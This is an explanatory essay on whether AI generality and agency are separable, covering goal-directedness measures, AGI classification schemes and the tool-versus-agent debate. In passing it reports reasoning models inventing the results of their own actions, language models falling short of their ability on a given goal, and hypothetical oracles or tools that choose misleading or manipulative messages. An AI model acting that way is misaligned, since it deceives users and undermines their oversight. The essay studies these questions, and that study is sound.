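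The result depends on where the experimenter draws the boundary of the system and which variables they include. If the model of the mouse left out the cheese, the mouse's position would appear to be what it valued. Kenton and colleagues accept this and say that what counts as a decision or a goal is relative to the chosen frame.

The causal test can matter for safety. Some researchers had proposed a content recommender designed to maximise the clicks predicted by a model of the user, instead of actual clicks. They argued that it would have no incentive to change the user's opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that developers usually build such models from past click data. If people had reacted differently to recommendations, the data would have been different, and so would the predicted clicks and the recommendations. By the causal test, such a system may therefore be influencing opinions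 in a goal-directed way.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

The causal definition gives only a yes or no. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, return to Dennett's idea and put a number on it. They ask how much better an observer can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by assuming that it acts at random. Entropy here is a measure of randomness, and the method has four steps:

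1. Choose a candidate goal and write it as a utility function, which gives each outcome a score.
2. For every average score that a system could achieve, find the most random behaviour that would achieve it. This produces a family of models that runs from hopeless to perfect at the goal and assumes as little else as possible.
3. See which of these models best predicts what the system really does.
4. Subtract how well pure guessing would have predicted it.

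As a formula, this is:

MEG = max over m of E[ Σ ( ln m(d | s) − ln(1/n) ) ]

Here m is one of the models from step 2, d is the action the system took, s is the information it had when it acted, and n is the number of actions available to it. The sum covers all of its decisions, and E is the average over the system's actual behavior.

MacDermott and colleagues work this out for another mouse, which sees cheese on its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best model in the family gives that direction a probability of 0.8, so its average log-probability is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or −0.50. Guessing at random between the two directions gives ln 0.5, or −0.69. The mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and one that picks a direction at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores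 0.69, because its behaviour depends just as much on where the cheese is.

Doubling every value in the utility function doesn't change the goal-directedness score. A system scores 0 for any goal it cannot affect, such as getting cheese when the system is a mouse and the cheese is behind glass. The maximum score grows with the number of decisions, reaching 6.9 for ten choices between two directions, so comparing scores from a short task and a long one is misleading.

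If researchers do not know what a system's goal might be, they can search a class of utility functions and take the highest goal-directedness score. They do not always have to consider distant outcomes, because a system that can affect next week only through the state of the world tomorrow must be at least as goal-directed towards tomorrow's state as towards next week's.

MacDermott and colleagues tried the measure in CliffWorld, a simulated 4-by-10 grid. A program starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right without entering the cliff squares along the top row, while a wind sometimes pushes it towards them. The score fell towards zero as the researchers mixed more random moves into a good program's behaviour. They then made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to as many as four. The program's score for that goal fell, because reaching a bigger target is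 weaker evidence that the program was aiming for it. The score stayed high when they searched for the goal that best explained the program's behaviour. The program was heading for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal described its behaviour better than the one it was given.

The score depends heavily on what the researchers measure. Any system that always does the same thing in the same situation is perfectly goal-directed towards its own actions, so it would be pointless to measure a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes. A system may also appear aimless if the researchers overlook the goal it pursues. The measure has the same problem with simple devices as Dennett's account. A thermostat that always chooses correctly between "on" and "off" scores 0.69 for keeping the room at 20 degrees, the same as the perfect mouse.

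The calculation also requires trying out many different behaviours in the system's environment, which may be far too slow outside small grids. Xu and Rivera propose a faster alternative. They call a policy goal-directed if it looks more like the product of a sparse reward, which is given in only a few situations, than of a reward spread over many. A sparse reward should favour policies that plan ahead. They train a classifier, a program that sorts examples into groups, to tell the two kinds of policy apart.

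In small artificial environments, a related classifier relied most on how often a policy stayed in place to separate reward-seeking policies from random ones. More goal-directed policies stayed in place less often and kept more options open. Xu and Rivera also trained copies of LLaMA-2-7B, a language model from Meta, on maths problems. Some copies received feedback on every word fragment and others on just one or ten. The classifier could tell them apart by their internal activity, even when their training used a different set of problems. This suggests that the kind of feedback leaves a detectable trace, but it is not yet evidence that a model trained with sparser feedback pursues a goal.

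### Agency or skill?

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) objects that the earlier measures confuse agency with skill. Tom Everitt helped to build those measures in *Discovering Agents* and *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. A mouse with a blocked nose might badly want cheese but smell it in the wrong place one time in five. If the researchers record only where the cheese is, this mouse scores 0.19, the same as a healthy mouse that doesn't always try. MacDermott and colleagues allowed for imperfect agents by including models at every level of success, but the score still falls as mistakes increase. The researchers could correct for the blocked nose by recording what the mouse smelled, but it is much harder to list everything that a language model has failed to notice or work out.

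Everitt and colleagues define goal-directedness instead as a system's propensity to use its resources and abilities to achieve a given goal. They compare how well it does with how well it could have done:

GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀)

R is the system's average result on the task, R₀ is the result of acting at random, and R* is the best result a system with the same relevant abilities could achieve. A score of 1 means the system made full use of its abilities, and 0 means it did no better than chance.

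For example, suppose that three models each have to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, and that picking blocks at random gives an average height of 15 cm. These figures are invented:

| Model | Height its abilities allow (R*) | Height it builds (R) | GD |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 17 cm | 16 cm | 0.5 |
| B | 16 cm | 16 cm | 1 |
| C | 17.4 cm | 16.8 cm | 0.75 |

Models A and B build equally tall towers, but A is able to build a taller one and B is not. Model C builds the tallest tower of the three but is still less goal-directed than B, because C could also have built a taller one.

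The hard part is finding R*. Everitt and colleagues find it by splitting a task into parts and testing each part separately. In their version of the tower task, the model can measure a block as often as it likes, but each measurement is off by a random amount, typically about 10% of the block's height. The researchers first ask the model only to estimate one block's height, and they record its errors. They then run 10,000 simulations in which they add errors of that size to the true heights and choose the two blocks that seem tallest. The average height of those towers is what the model should achieve if it measures as carefully during the full task as it did when estimating a single block.

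In another task, the model is given the heights of the blocks and has to divide the blocks into two towers as close in height as possible. In a harder version, it also has to build the towers step by step, while 20% of its actions go wrong at random and Wikipedia excerpts sometimes interrupt it. The final task adds the unreliable measurements to this harder version.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in March and April 2025: three of Google's Gemini models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each model did every task 30 times with three, four and five blocks. Most did not fully use their abilities towards the goal. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but even they seemed to fall slightly short on the two tasks that involved measuring. That gap was too small to be certain.

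Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was only a step in a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, noted that it should probably measure them several times, and built a poor pair of towers anyway. The researchers checked whether the models were losing track in a longer conversation and found that this didn't explain the drop.

The results also separate agency from skill more directly. No model built the towers perfectly amid errors and interruptions, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet still scored very high on goal-directedness because they built about as well as when building was their only task. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o scored lower because they were almost flawless at building in isolation but no better than the others on the full task. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, though it still performed well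 below its ability, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse.

Companies have since replaced all eight models with far more capable ones, so these scores don't show how current systems would perform. The experiment also left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and have since become common. Everitt and colleagues tried some, but these often invented the results of their own actions, which made systematic testing difficult.

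The method assumes that a model tries harder on a small task than on the same step of a larger one. If a model makes little effort on either, the researchers will underestimate its abilities, and it will appear to be doing its best. The method also measures only how well a model pursues the goal in its instructions. Developers often train models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, and a model that stops after one measurement might be pursuing those goals effectively. A low score is therefore evidence that the model is not fully committed to the user's goal, but it doesn't show that the model lacks agency.

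### Whether a goal persists

A mouse that has only ever found cheese on the right will head right every time. It might want cheese, or it might only have learned to go right, and the measure that MacDermott and colleagues propose gives both explanations the maximum score. Only moving the cheese would distinguish them. The researchers acknowledge that their measure describes behaviour in the situations they sampled, and that the score can change in other situations. Even two nearly identical programs can get very different scores if their first steps differ and lead them to different parts of the environment. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that deliberate changes like those in *Discovering Agents* might distinguish true goals from accidental ones, but they leave this to future work.

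The causal test changes the situation only in ways the experimenter has thought of. A system that goes to the cheese wherever the experimenter puts it may still go somewhere else in a larger maze.

The block-building experiments offer a little evidence that how fully a model pursues a goal it has just been given stays fairly constant across tasks. Models that scored well on one task tended to score well on the others, and the order was similar in a separate test of how willingly they rebuilt a tower that kept falling down, although the Gemini models did not fit the pattern. However, all the tests used one simple world of blocks, and Everitt and colleagues say that a proper test would need hundreds of tasks in tens of different domains. The results are also not evidence that a model would keep any particular goal from one situation to the next.

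Other researchers measure what they call agent drift, a gradual departure from a system's original behaviour or intent. Lassiter and Bent describe one index that includes how similar a system's outputs remain and how consistently it uses its tools. But a system can keep the same goal while its behaviour changes, as a guard dog does when it takes a different route every night. It can also behave consistently without having a goal, as a garden sprinkler does.

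With language models, it isn't obvious what would have the goal. The same model can behave very differently under different instructions, so one might regard it as a single agent with changing goals, a series of short-lived agents or no agent at all. *Position* (2025), a paper on agents built from language models, argues that researchers should measure how far these systems meet the criteria for being agents, including those for identity, instead of assuming they do.

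If researchers could look inside a network and work out the procedure it has learned, they could perhaps see which outcomes it selects for and predict what it would do in untested situations. MacDermott and colleagues thought in 2024 that this research was still at an early stage, and that measuring behaviour was more practical for the time being.

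## The argument that the two are separable

The statement that generality and agency are separate properties can mean three things:

- The concepts differ. Someone could know exactly how general a system is without knowing whether it pursues a goal.
- Every combination is possible. A system could have a great deal of one property and little or none of the other.
- The two vary independently in real systems. Knowing how general a system is would not help anyone guess how much agency it has.

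Saying that generality and agency are separable can mean that they are different concepts, that a system can have one without the other, or that they don't tend to occur together in real systems. Each claim goes further than the one before. Having three equal sides and having three equal angles are different concepts, but no triangle on flat paper has one without the other. A person can be tall without being heavy, but tall people still tend to weigh more. Whether generality and agency occur together in real systems depends largely on what developers choose to build. The first two claims don't depend on those choices, so existing classifications and thought experiments are enough to test them.

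Measures of generality and agency support the claim that the two concepts differ, because a researcher could apply either kind of measure without the data for the other. But their designers set out to isolate one property, so this is unsurprising. Classifications made for other purposes, such as tracking progress or writing rules, are a more independent check.

### Levels of skill and levels of autonomy

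Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind published an influential position paper, *Levels of AGI*, in 2023 and have revised it since. It grades AI on a grid, with performance down the side and generality across the top:

| Performance | Narrow: one clear task or set of tasks | General: a wide range of non-physical tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | Calculator software, compilers | Services that pass tasks to people, such as Amazon Mechanical Turk |
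| 1: Emerging (equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person) | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent (at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults) | Siri, Alexa, IBM's Watson | None yet |
| 3: Expert (at least the 90th percentile) | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | None yet |
| 4: Exceptional (at least the 99th percentile) | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
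| 5: Superhuman (better than everyone) | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | None yet (artificial superintelligence) |

The percentiles compare a system only with adults who have the relevant skill, so people who can't write English don't count in a test of English writing. To earn a general rating, a system must reach the standard on most mental tasks, including learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. In 2023, ChatGPT could write a competent short essay but was at the emerging level on most tasks, so Morris and colleagues rated it "Emerging AGI". They don't list the tasks or say how many a system must pass, though they expect the share to be very high but below 100%. The examples and the empty cells mostly date from September 2023, and models have improved a lot since then.

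Neither dimension of the grid involves goals. Stockfish is a chess engine that searches ahead, so it is an agent on the board by the causal test. AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein, and we can explain its answers without attributing a goal to it. Both systems are in the same cell, so a system's position on the grid doesn't show whether it is an agent.

Morris and colleagues put autonomy on a separate scale, which describes how people and AI share the work:

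| Autonomy | Division of work | Example | Capability needed | Possible risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | People do everything | Sketching with a pencil | None | None new |
| 1: Tool | A person controls the task and automates the dull parts | Checking grammar | Possible with emerging narrow AI, likely with competent narrow AI | Loss of skills, disruption of industries |
| 2: Consultant | The AI does substantial work, but only when someone calls on it | Summarising documents | Possible with competent narrow AI, likely with expert narrow AI or emerging AGI | Too much trust, radicalisation, manipulation |
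| 3: Collaborator | A person and the AI work as equals | Training with a chess program | Possible with emerging AGI, likely with expert narrow AI or competent AGI | Attachment to AI as if to a person, rapid social change |
| 4: Expert | The AI leads, and a person guides it or does subtasks | Scientific discovery led by AI | Possible with exceptional narrow AI, likely with expert AGI | Mass job losses, widespread ennui |
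| 5: Agent | The AI is fully autonomous | Autonomous personal assistants | Likely with exceptional AGI or superintelligence | AI with the wrong goals, concentration of power |

Greater capability makes higher levels of autonomy possible but doesn't determine which level people choose. Even when cars can drive themselves everywhere, a driving instructor will want one that the learner has to steer. Similarly, a company could build an AGI and let it work only when someone asks it to.

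The table does make full autonomy depend on generality, since it lists only exceptional AGI and superintelligence as likely to unlock it. Yet Morris and colleagues also expect that a car able to drive itself everywhere would count as narrow AI. These statements are consistent only because the researchers assume that a fully autonomous AI can be trusted to act as people want and to consult them when needed, which takes broad social skills. They therefore think autonomy needs generality to work well, but a narrow system could still run without supervision.

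Other classifications separate autonomy from capability even more sharply. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) describes how one agent would handle the same request, for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States, at five levels of autonomy. The model's capability and agency stay the same, and only the user's role changes. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) gives an agent one rating for what it can do and another for what an organisation allows it to do. The capability rating limits what the organisation can permit, but the organisation can permit less.

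These distinctions are easy to overlook in practice. Lassiter and Bent report that most evaluations of agents' autonomy rely on capability benchmarks. Autonomy measured this way will rise with capability because the two measurements are largely the same.

None of these scales measures agency, though.

### Four dimensions of an agent

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, come closer to agency, because one of their scales concerns goals. They rate a system from 0 to 5 on four dimensions:

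- Autonomy is how far the system acts without outside direction. They adapt this scale from the levels of driving automation.
- Efficacy is how much the system can affect its surroundings, adjusted for how much those surroundings matter. A system with a small effect on the physical world scores 3, the same as one with complete control of a simulation.
- Goal complexity runs from no goal, through a single goal and then many subgoals that the system has to balance, to a system that generates its own goals.
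- Generality runs from no ability at all, through a single task and then a family of related tasks such as board games, to everything that people can do with their minds.

They apply the scales to four systems, including Waymo's self-driving car:

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
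| Waymo | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

More generality does not always bring more autonomy. Among AlphaGo, Waymo, ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the more autonomous system is the less general one in three of the six possible pairs. AlphaGo is more autonomous but less general than ChatGPT-3.5, and Waymo is more autonomous but less general than both ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude. In the other three pairs, AlphaGo and Claude tie on autonomy, the two language models tie on generality, and AlphaGo and Waymo rank in the same order on both scales.

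The ratings are less informative about agency. Only ChatGPT-3.5 and Waymo switch order when the systems are ranked by goal complexity instead of generality. Goal complexity also measures how complicated a goal the system can handle, which is largely a matter of skill. A guard dog would score low even if it relentlessly pursued its one goal of keeping strangers out. ChatGPT-3.5 scores 3 because it responded sensibly to complicated requests, even though Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say it lacked the reasoning to break the harder ones into subtasks.

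Kasirzadeh and Gabriel made all of these ratings by their own judgment, comparing each system with written descriptions of the levels. They chose the four systems to illustrate the method, and all four are now old. AlphaGo dates from 2016, and the newest, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024. They also note that a system's profile changes when developers add tools or memory. The reversals are therefore plausible examples of the properties varying separately, but they are too few and too informal to show how often this happens.

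Their framework also counts generality as part of agency, which is awkward for anyone who wants to separate the two. By this standard, AlphaGo is less of an agent than Claude partly because it plays only Go. But Kasirzadeh and Gabriel reached their four dimensions by comparing seven definitions of agents from computer science. They found autonomy, efficacy and goals in all seven, but some did not explicitly mention generality. Someone can therefore leave generality out of the meaning of "agent" and still use the other three scales.

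Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, adopted the same definition of an agent but changed only one part of it. They wrote three versions of a story in which an AI hacks bank accounts, and about 50 people read each version. The readers then rated how far the user and the AI had caused the theft, from 0 to 100:

| Who decides | User | AI |
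|---|---|---|
| The user chooses the goal and the method | 82 | 62 |
| The user chooses the goal, and the AI chooses the method | 51 | 80 |
| The AI chooses the goal and the method | 48 | 78 |

The AI is equally general in all three versions. Readers evidently had no trouble imagining the same AI with different amounts of freedom, and the amount of freedom changed whom they held responsible. This supports the claim that generality and agency are different concepts, but not the claim that every combination of them is possible, because a story can describe a machine that nobody could build.

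### Can a broad system have no goals?

A system can be high or low in generality and high or low in agency, and three of the four combinations are easy to find. A pocket calculator is low in both, a chess engine has agency on the board but is narrow, and people are high in both. The fourth combination, broad competence without agency, is disputed.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that a language model trained only to reproduce the patterns of human text is not goal-directed, and that developers usually make it so with further training. Such a model could still be general, because people write recipes, contracts and proofs, and a model that predicts what they would write next can attempt all of these. It could do this by working out which words are likely, without choosing any for their effect on a reader. This is a reasonable description of how such a model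 is trained, but the paper does not measure the model's agency. Early models of this kind could attempt many tasks but performed them at a low level, so they don't show whether a pure predictor could match skilled adults at most tasks.

### Legg and Hutter's formula

One objection is that intelligence without a goal makes no sense. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter turn their definition of intelligence, which requires an agent with goals, into a formula:

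Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in E

- π is the system. It can be any rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives a probability for each possible next action.
- μ is an environment, such as a game. It responds to each action with an observation and a reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
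- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the system can expect to collect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the weight of the environment in the total.
- Υ(π), the total, is the system's universal intelligence.

The goal doesn't have its own term. It is part of the environment, which determines what earns a reward.

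If there were only three environments, with complexities of 2, 4 and 10 bits, their weights would be 1/4, 1/16 and 1/1024. A chess specialist that earns no reward in the two simple environments and the full reward in the complex one would score about 0.001. A crude learner that earns rewards of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1 would score about 0.175. Legg and Hutter similarly compare Deep Blue with a simple program that records which actions have brought reward, and they rank the simple program higher. The formula combines generality and performance in one number.

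Nobody can calculate K exactly, so Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, looked for a practical substitute for the full measure. Legg and Hutter justify the weights by Occam's razor, the principle that people should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects that justification. The choice of weights matters because the chess specialist would win if the complex environment had the greatest weight.

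The formula can formally be applied to systems that are not agents. Legg and Hutter say that π could be a program that prints the digits of a square root. Such a program might collect some reward, since some environments give the maximum reward whatever the system does. The score does not depend on why a system chose its actions.

Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence can score a predictor that has no goals. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when someone tosses two coins, and wins money for a correct guess. If the coins are biased so that two heads come up 90% of the time, a program that reports the most likely result will always output "two" and win 90% of the time, even if its calculation doesn't involve the money.

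But E also contains a version of the game that rewards wrong guesses. The predictor will still guess "two" and win only 10% of the time, but a system that learns from its rewards can switch to "none" and win at least 90% of the time. The reversed rule takes little extra code to describe, so this environment has a similar weight. To score well across all of E, a system has to change its choices when their effects change, which is how the causal test identifies an agent.

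The objection is therefore right about this kind of intelligence. *What is Intelligence?*, published by MIRI, a research institute concerned with AI risk, calls it the "optimization power" concept. The name fits because the formula measures how well a system steers towards rewards in many settings, so it combines generality with agency. This doesn't show that a system needs agency to be good at many tasks that don't involve steering towards anything.

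Legg and Hutter describe a counterpart to their formula for tasks of this kind:

| Environment | Ideal system | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Passive: the system only predicts | Solomonoff induction | C-Test |
| Active: the system's actions have effects | AIXI | Universal intelligence |

The C-Test consists of puzzles such as continuing the series a, d, g, j (the answer is m). Solomonoff induction is a mathematical method for predicting how any series will continue. It considers every program that could have produced the series so far, gives shorter programs more weight, and combines their predictions. AIXI uses the same kind of prediction to estimate the results of each possible action, then chooses the action with the highest expected reward.

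In this theory, the predictor can already learn any pattern that a computer could produce, and adding a rule for choosing actions makes it an agent. The idea of a system that can predict in any domain but has no goals is therefore at least coherent. However, nobody can build one this way, because neither the ideal predictor nor the ideal agent can run on a real computer.

Legg and Hutter prefer active tests because success in the real world takes "more than an insightful spectator". They allow that a system without any objective might be intelligent in an abstract sense, but say that nobody could observe its intelligence and that this intelligence would have no practical consequence. This is too strong, because anyone can compare a program's rain forecasts with the weather, and a farmer can use them to decide when to cut hay. Accuracy may only be the standard by which people judge the program,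 rather than the program's goal, just as people judge maps by their accuracy even though maps have no goals.

### Must a general intelligence set its own goals?

Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, makes goals part of general intelligence in another way. He lists seven things that it requires, including reasoning, learning, common sense and the ability to define and adjust one's own goals. His argument about goals has four steps:

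1. A general intelligence must be able to set its own goals.
2. Organisms can do this because they constantly build and maintain themselves. A cell makes its own proteins and membranes, and its first goal is to stay alive.
3. An algorithm's goals always come from outside, from the people who supply its instructions, objectives and data.
4. General intelligence is therefore extremely unlikely to come from current methods in AI.

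In *The Start Button Problem*, Calderonio (2025) reviews several definitions of AGI and concludes that they require both generality and agency. Under one of them, by Roli and colleagues, a truly general AI must identify and refine its goals without human intervention. Calderonio then questions whether machines can act at all. He imagines a car factory that runs by itself once someone presses a button. When a part is missing, the robots change the design and build a working car without it. He argues that the robots still have not decided anything, because they are carrying out a program that already provided for such adaptation.

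Jaeger's argument starts with a choice of definition. Like the definition in the 2007 book, it limits what deserves the name, but a system without goals could still be good at a very wide range of tasks. Jaeger accepts that algorithms may outdo people at specific mental tasks, and calls this "algorithmic mimicry". He also says that bacteria are agents, although they can do very little apart from tasks such as swimming towards food and away from toxins. If generality means only range of skill, his view allows for agents with almost no generality and for machines that have broad skills but no agency.

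Jaeger's second and third steps concern where a goal comes from, not whether it explains what a system does. A guard dog gets its aim from breeders and trainers, yet it still goes round the house to head off a burglar. The factory robots work around the missing part no matter who pressed the button. Jaeger could answer that the dog also has goals nobody gave it, such as staying alive, and that a program has none. If he is right, generality and agency are even more separable, because every AI built by current methods would lack agency in his sense, however many tasks it could do.

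### Planning as a general ability

A harder objection to answer is that planning is itself one of the abilities a general system needs. *Large language models for artificial general intelligence (AGI)* (2025), a survey, claims that truly general intelligence requires goal-oriented behaviour. It argues that awareness of goals helps a system select relevant knowledge, generalise what it has learned and manage several tasks.

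Legg and Hutter illustrate the value of planning with a playground slide. On each turn, a program can rest at the bottom for a small reward or climb for none. If it climbs, it slides down on the next turn and gets sixteen times the reward for resting on that turn. The rewards halve every turn, but climbing and sliding still brings about five times the reward of resting twice. A program that considers only the next reward will rest, while one that looks two turns ahead will climb. A system that cannot plan therefore fails at some very simple tasks. People can also persuade, delegate and recover from setbacks, so a system that matched all their abilities would need these skills as well as planning, and together they are much of what an agent needs.

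The usual reply is that having a skill differs from using it for a goal of one's own. A crime novelist can work out how to poison someone and mislead the police without doing either. Similarly, a system could plan a product launch when asked, and then stop. The block-building experiments are slight evidence that a model can have a skill without using it.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that a system's skill does not determine its goal. Having a goal means preferring it to its opposite, and the paper describes this preference as an arbitrary choice. Someone who understands chess well enough to win can use the same understanding to lose as quickly as possible. A system could therefore know everything about chess and favour neither winning nor losing until a user specified one. The paper adds that a goal-directed system needs a lasting record of what it values so that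 it can keep pursuing it. A planner that forgot each request as soon as it answered would have no such record.

This reply works well for tasks that end with an answer, but some tasks consist of acting over a long time. Morris and colleagues discuss a test proposed by Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, in which an AI receives $100,000 and has several months to turn it into $1 million. A written plan would not pass, because the system would have to replace any supplier that failed to deliver and drop any method that stopped making money. By the causal test, a system that passed would be an agent with respect to the money, even though someone else chose the goal.

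Whether full generality is possible without agency therefore depends on the list of tasks. If the list contains only questions and predictions, these arguments do not rule it out. If the list includes running a business for several months, a fully general system must be able to act as an agent for as long as the task lasts. It would not have to want money before someone set the task, or continue running the business after the task ended.

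## Whether general systems become agents in practice

Even if a general system can exist without goals, general systems may rarely remain without them in practice. People who own a system that can plan almost anything have good reasons to let it carry out its plans, and training that makes a model better at long tasks may also make it more persistent. If so, generality and agency would be correlated, and a general system would probably be an agent. People have argued about this since at least 2011, long before they had a general system to test their arguments on.

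### Google Maps and the last step of the program

The best-known round of the dispute began in 2012, when Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a critique of the Singularity Institute (later MIRI). The institute was studying how to give a superintelligent agent safe goals. In the part of the critique that a LessWrong user reposted as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, he objected that the institute had just assumed that general AI would be an agent. His counterexample was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and traffic and displays the best one. There is no reason for it to trick the driver, who can change the settings or ignore the advice.

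Karnofsky described tools and agents as programs that share a first step:

1. Work out which action would do most for some quantity, such as arriving early, given a fixed set of data.
2. If the program is a tool, explain that action to the user, along with its likely consequences and the alternatives. If it is an agent, carry the action out.

If programmers can separate scoring the options from acting on them, they can build software that reports the results to a user instead of acting. Karnofsky thought they could do this with nearly all modern software. He was less confident that intelligence always involves scoring options before acting, but he still expected general AI to work as a tool by default.

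He also answered some objections in advance. He argued that a tool could run a set number of rounds of self-improvement and then stop, and that a tool that needed more data could explain why instead of going to get it. Anyone who released an agent to get ahead of rivals would be ignoring ordinary caution, so he thought security measures would help more than a theory of safe goals.

His account supports the view that generality and agency are separable, because the same planning ability serves either kind of program. But it is weak evidence that tools will remain tools, since anyone who controls the program can replace the last step. Several readers said so under the repost. One wrote that people already had both search engines and cleaning robots, and would want both kinds of general AI. Another joked that a tool with the goal of peace on earth would display "press Enter for achieving peace".

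### When an explanation is an action

In *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, denies that explaining a plan is a simple step. He points out that Deep Blue could justify a pawn move only with a tree of billions of continuations. A planner might likewise propose a DNA sequence that cures cancer, and nobody could check its reasons. It would have to select a few facts to present, so its programmers would have to specify what makes a good explanation. If they defined it as the one that left the user's beliefs closest to the truth, the machine would be selecting words for their effect on a person. If they defined it as the one that led to the best outcome, the machine might tell the user something false that prompted the right action.

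A machine that selects its words this way is an agent by the causal test, even if it can only print text. But programmers can avoid this design. *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”* suggests that a tool separates choosing an answer from choosing how to present it.

Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 16*, notes for a reading group on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, compares two programs for a factory owner who wants paperclips. One looks for the plan that would produce the most paperclips if the owner followed it. The other looks for the message that would lead to the most paperclips once the owner had read it. The first may print a plan so unappealing that the owner throws it away, while the second will print something persuasive. Only the second program is an agent with respect to paperclips, though the first could still do harm if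 the owner overlooked something in the plan.

Bostrom had doubts about both tools and oracles (systems that only answer questions). According to Grace's summary in *Superintelligence 15*, he thought an oracle could be a tool or an agent that acts only through its answers. He compared oracles with genies, which carry out one command and wait for the next, and sovereigns, which pursue long-range aims on their own. He thought each kind could more or less emulate the others, so they differ more in how people might control them than in what they can ultimately do.

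An oracle that aimed to be right as often as possible might encourage people to ask easy questions, or make the world simpler and so easier to predict. This danger arises only if the oracle has such a goal, and a system can be accurate without one, as a thermometer is.

Bostrom worried that a powerful tool would have to search through a vast number of plans, and might find one that achieved the result in a way its designers never imagined. One reader in Grace's group took him to mean that a strong enough search is more or less a goal. But Grace had pointed out in her notes that a powerful tool doesn't have to search for plans. Given a description of what someone intends to do, it could describe the main consequences, selecting its words for accuracy.

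*Tools want to become agents* considers a tool that searches for plans. If someone asks it for the best way to achieve a goal with the resources they have, and those resources include the AI itself, the best plan may be to let the AI act. This is a more careful version of the forum reply about bananas, but it has the same gap, because the tool has only given advice and a person still has to decide whether to turn it into an agent.

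### Why people might prefer agents

Karnofsky said that most software advises people. Yudkowsky answered that people notice the software that requires their input and overlook the rest. Computers rearrange their memory and cars change their fuel mix without a person approving it. These examples show autonomy more than agency, since a fuel controller is closer to a thermostat than to a guard dog. But they also show that people readily let machines act without approval.

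The writer Gwern Branwen developed this into an economic argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, based on Amdahl's law. Under this law, speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the other parts come to take up most of the time. Suppose a program takes nine minutes to prepare a decision and a person takes one minute to approve it. If the program becomes ten times faster, the whole process takes 1.9 minutes, and more than half of that is the person's approval. Even an instantaneous program could not bring the time below one minute. Each improvement in the program therefore gives its owner a stronger reason to remove the person.

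Gwern illustrates this with advanced chess, in which people play with a computer's help. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mainly chose among the program's suggestions. By about 2007, players increasingly won by exploiting human mistakes, some as trivial as a misplaced click.

A system administrator commenting on Karnofsky's critique in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* described the same progression in his own work. He writes a program that answers a question, and once it does so reliably, he lets it act with as little human input as possible. He said it took him years of mistakes to learn to do this without the programs making a mess.

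The economic argument for agents is convincing for trading and chess, where speed or precision decides who wins. It is weaker when a mistake would have serious consequences, or when people don't know what they want until they have seen the options. Spreadsheets have been around for decades and still mostly do nothing until someone types. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of disaster may slow the shift to agents, but expects the economic pressure to continue.

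The pressure also applies to narrow systems, such as trading programs and autopilots. So by itself, the argument gives reason to expect more agents of every kind, but doesn't explain why general systems in particular would be agents. Generality does make agents cheaper to build, because one general model in one scaffold can attempt thousands of jobs without needing engineers for each new one, as a narrow agent would.

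Gwern also argues that agents learn better than tools because they can choose what to learn from. Researchers who check a medical trial's results as they arrive can often end it with a fraction of the patients that a fixed plan would require. Neural networks also make choices, such as which parts of an input to devote most of their computation to. Since an agent can always refrain from acting, the best agent should do at least as well as the best tool, if it has enough data to learn when to refrain.

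This argument uses "action" very broadly. A network that gives more weight to one word in a sentence affects only its own calculation, and a rule for when to stop a drug trial serves only to learn about that drug. Neither involves plans to change the wider world. Language models also acquired most of their breadth by predicting text that people had already written, without acting on anything.

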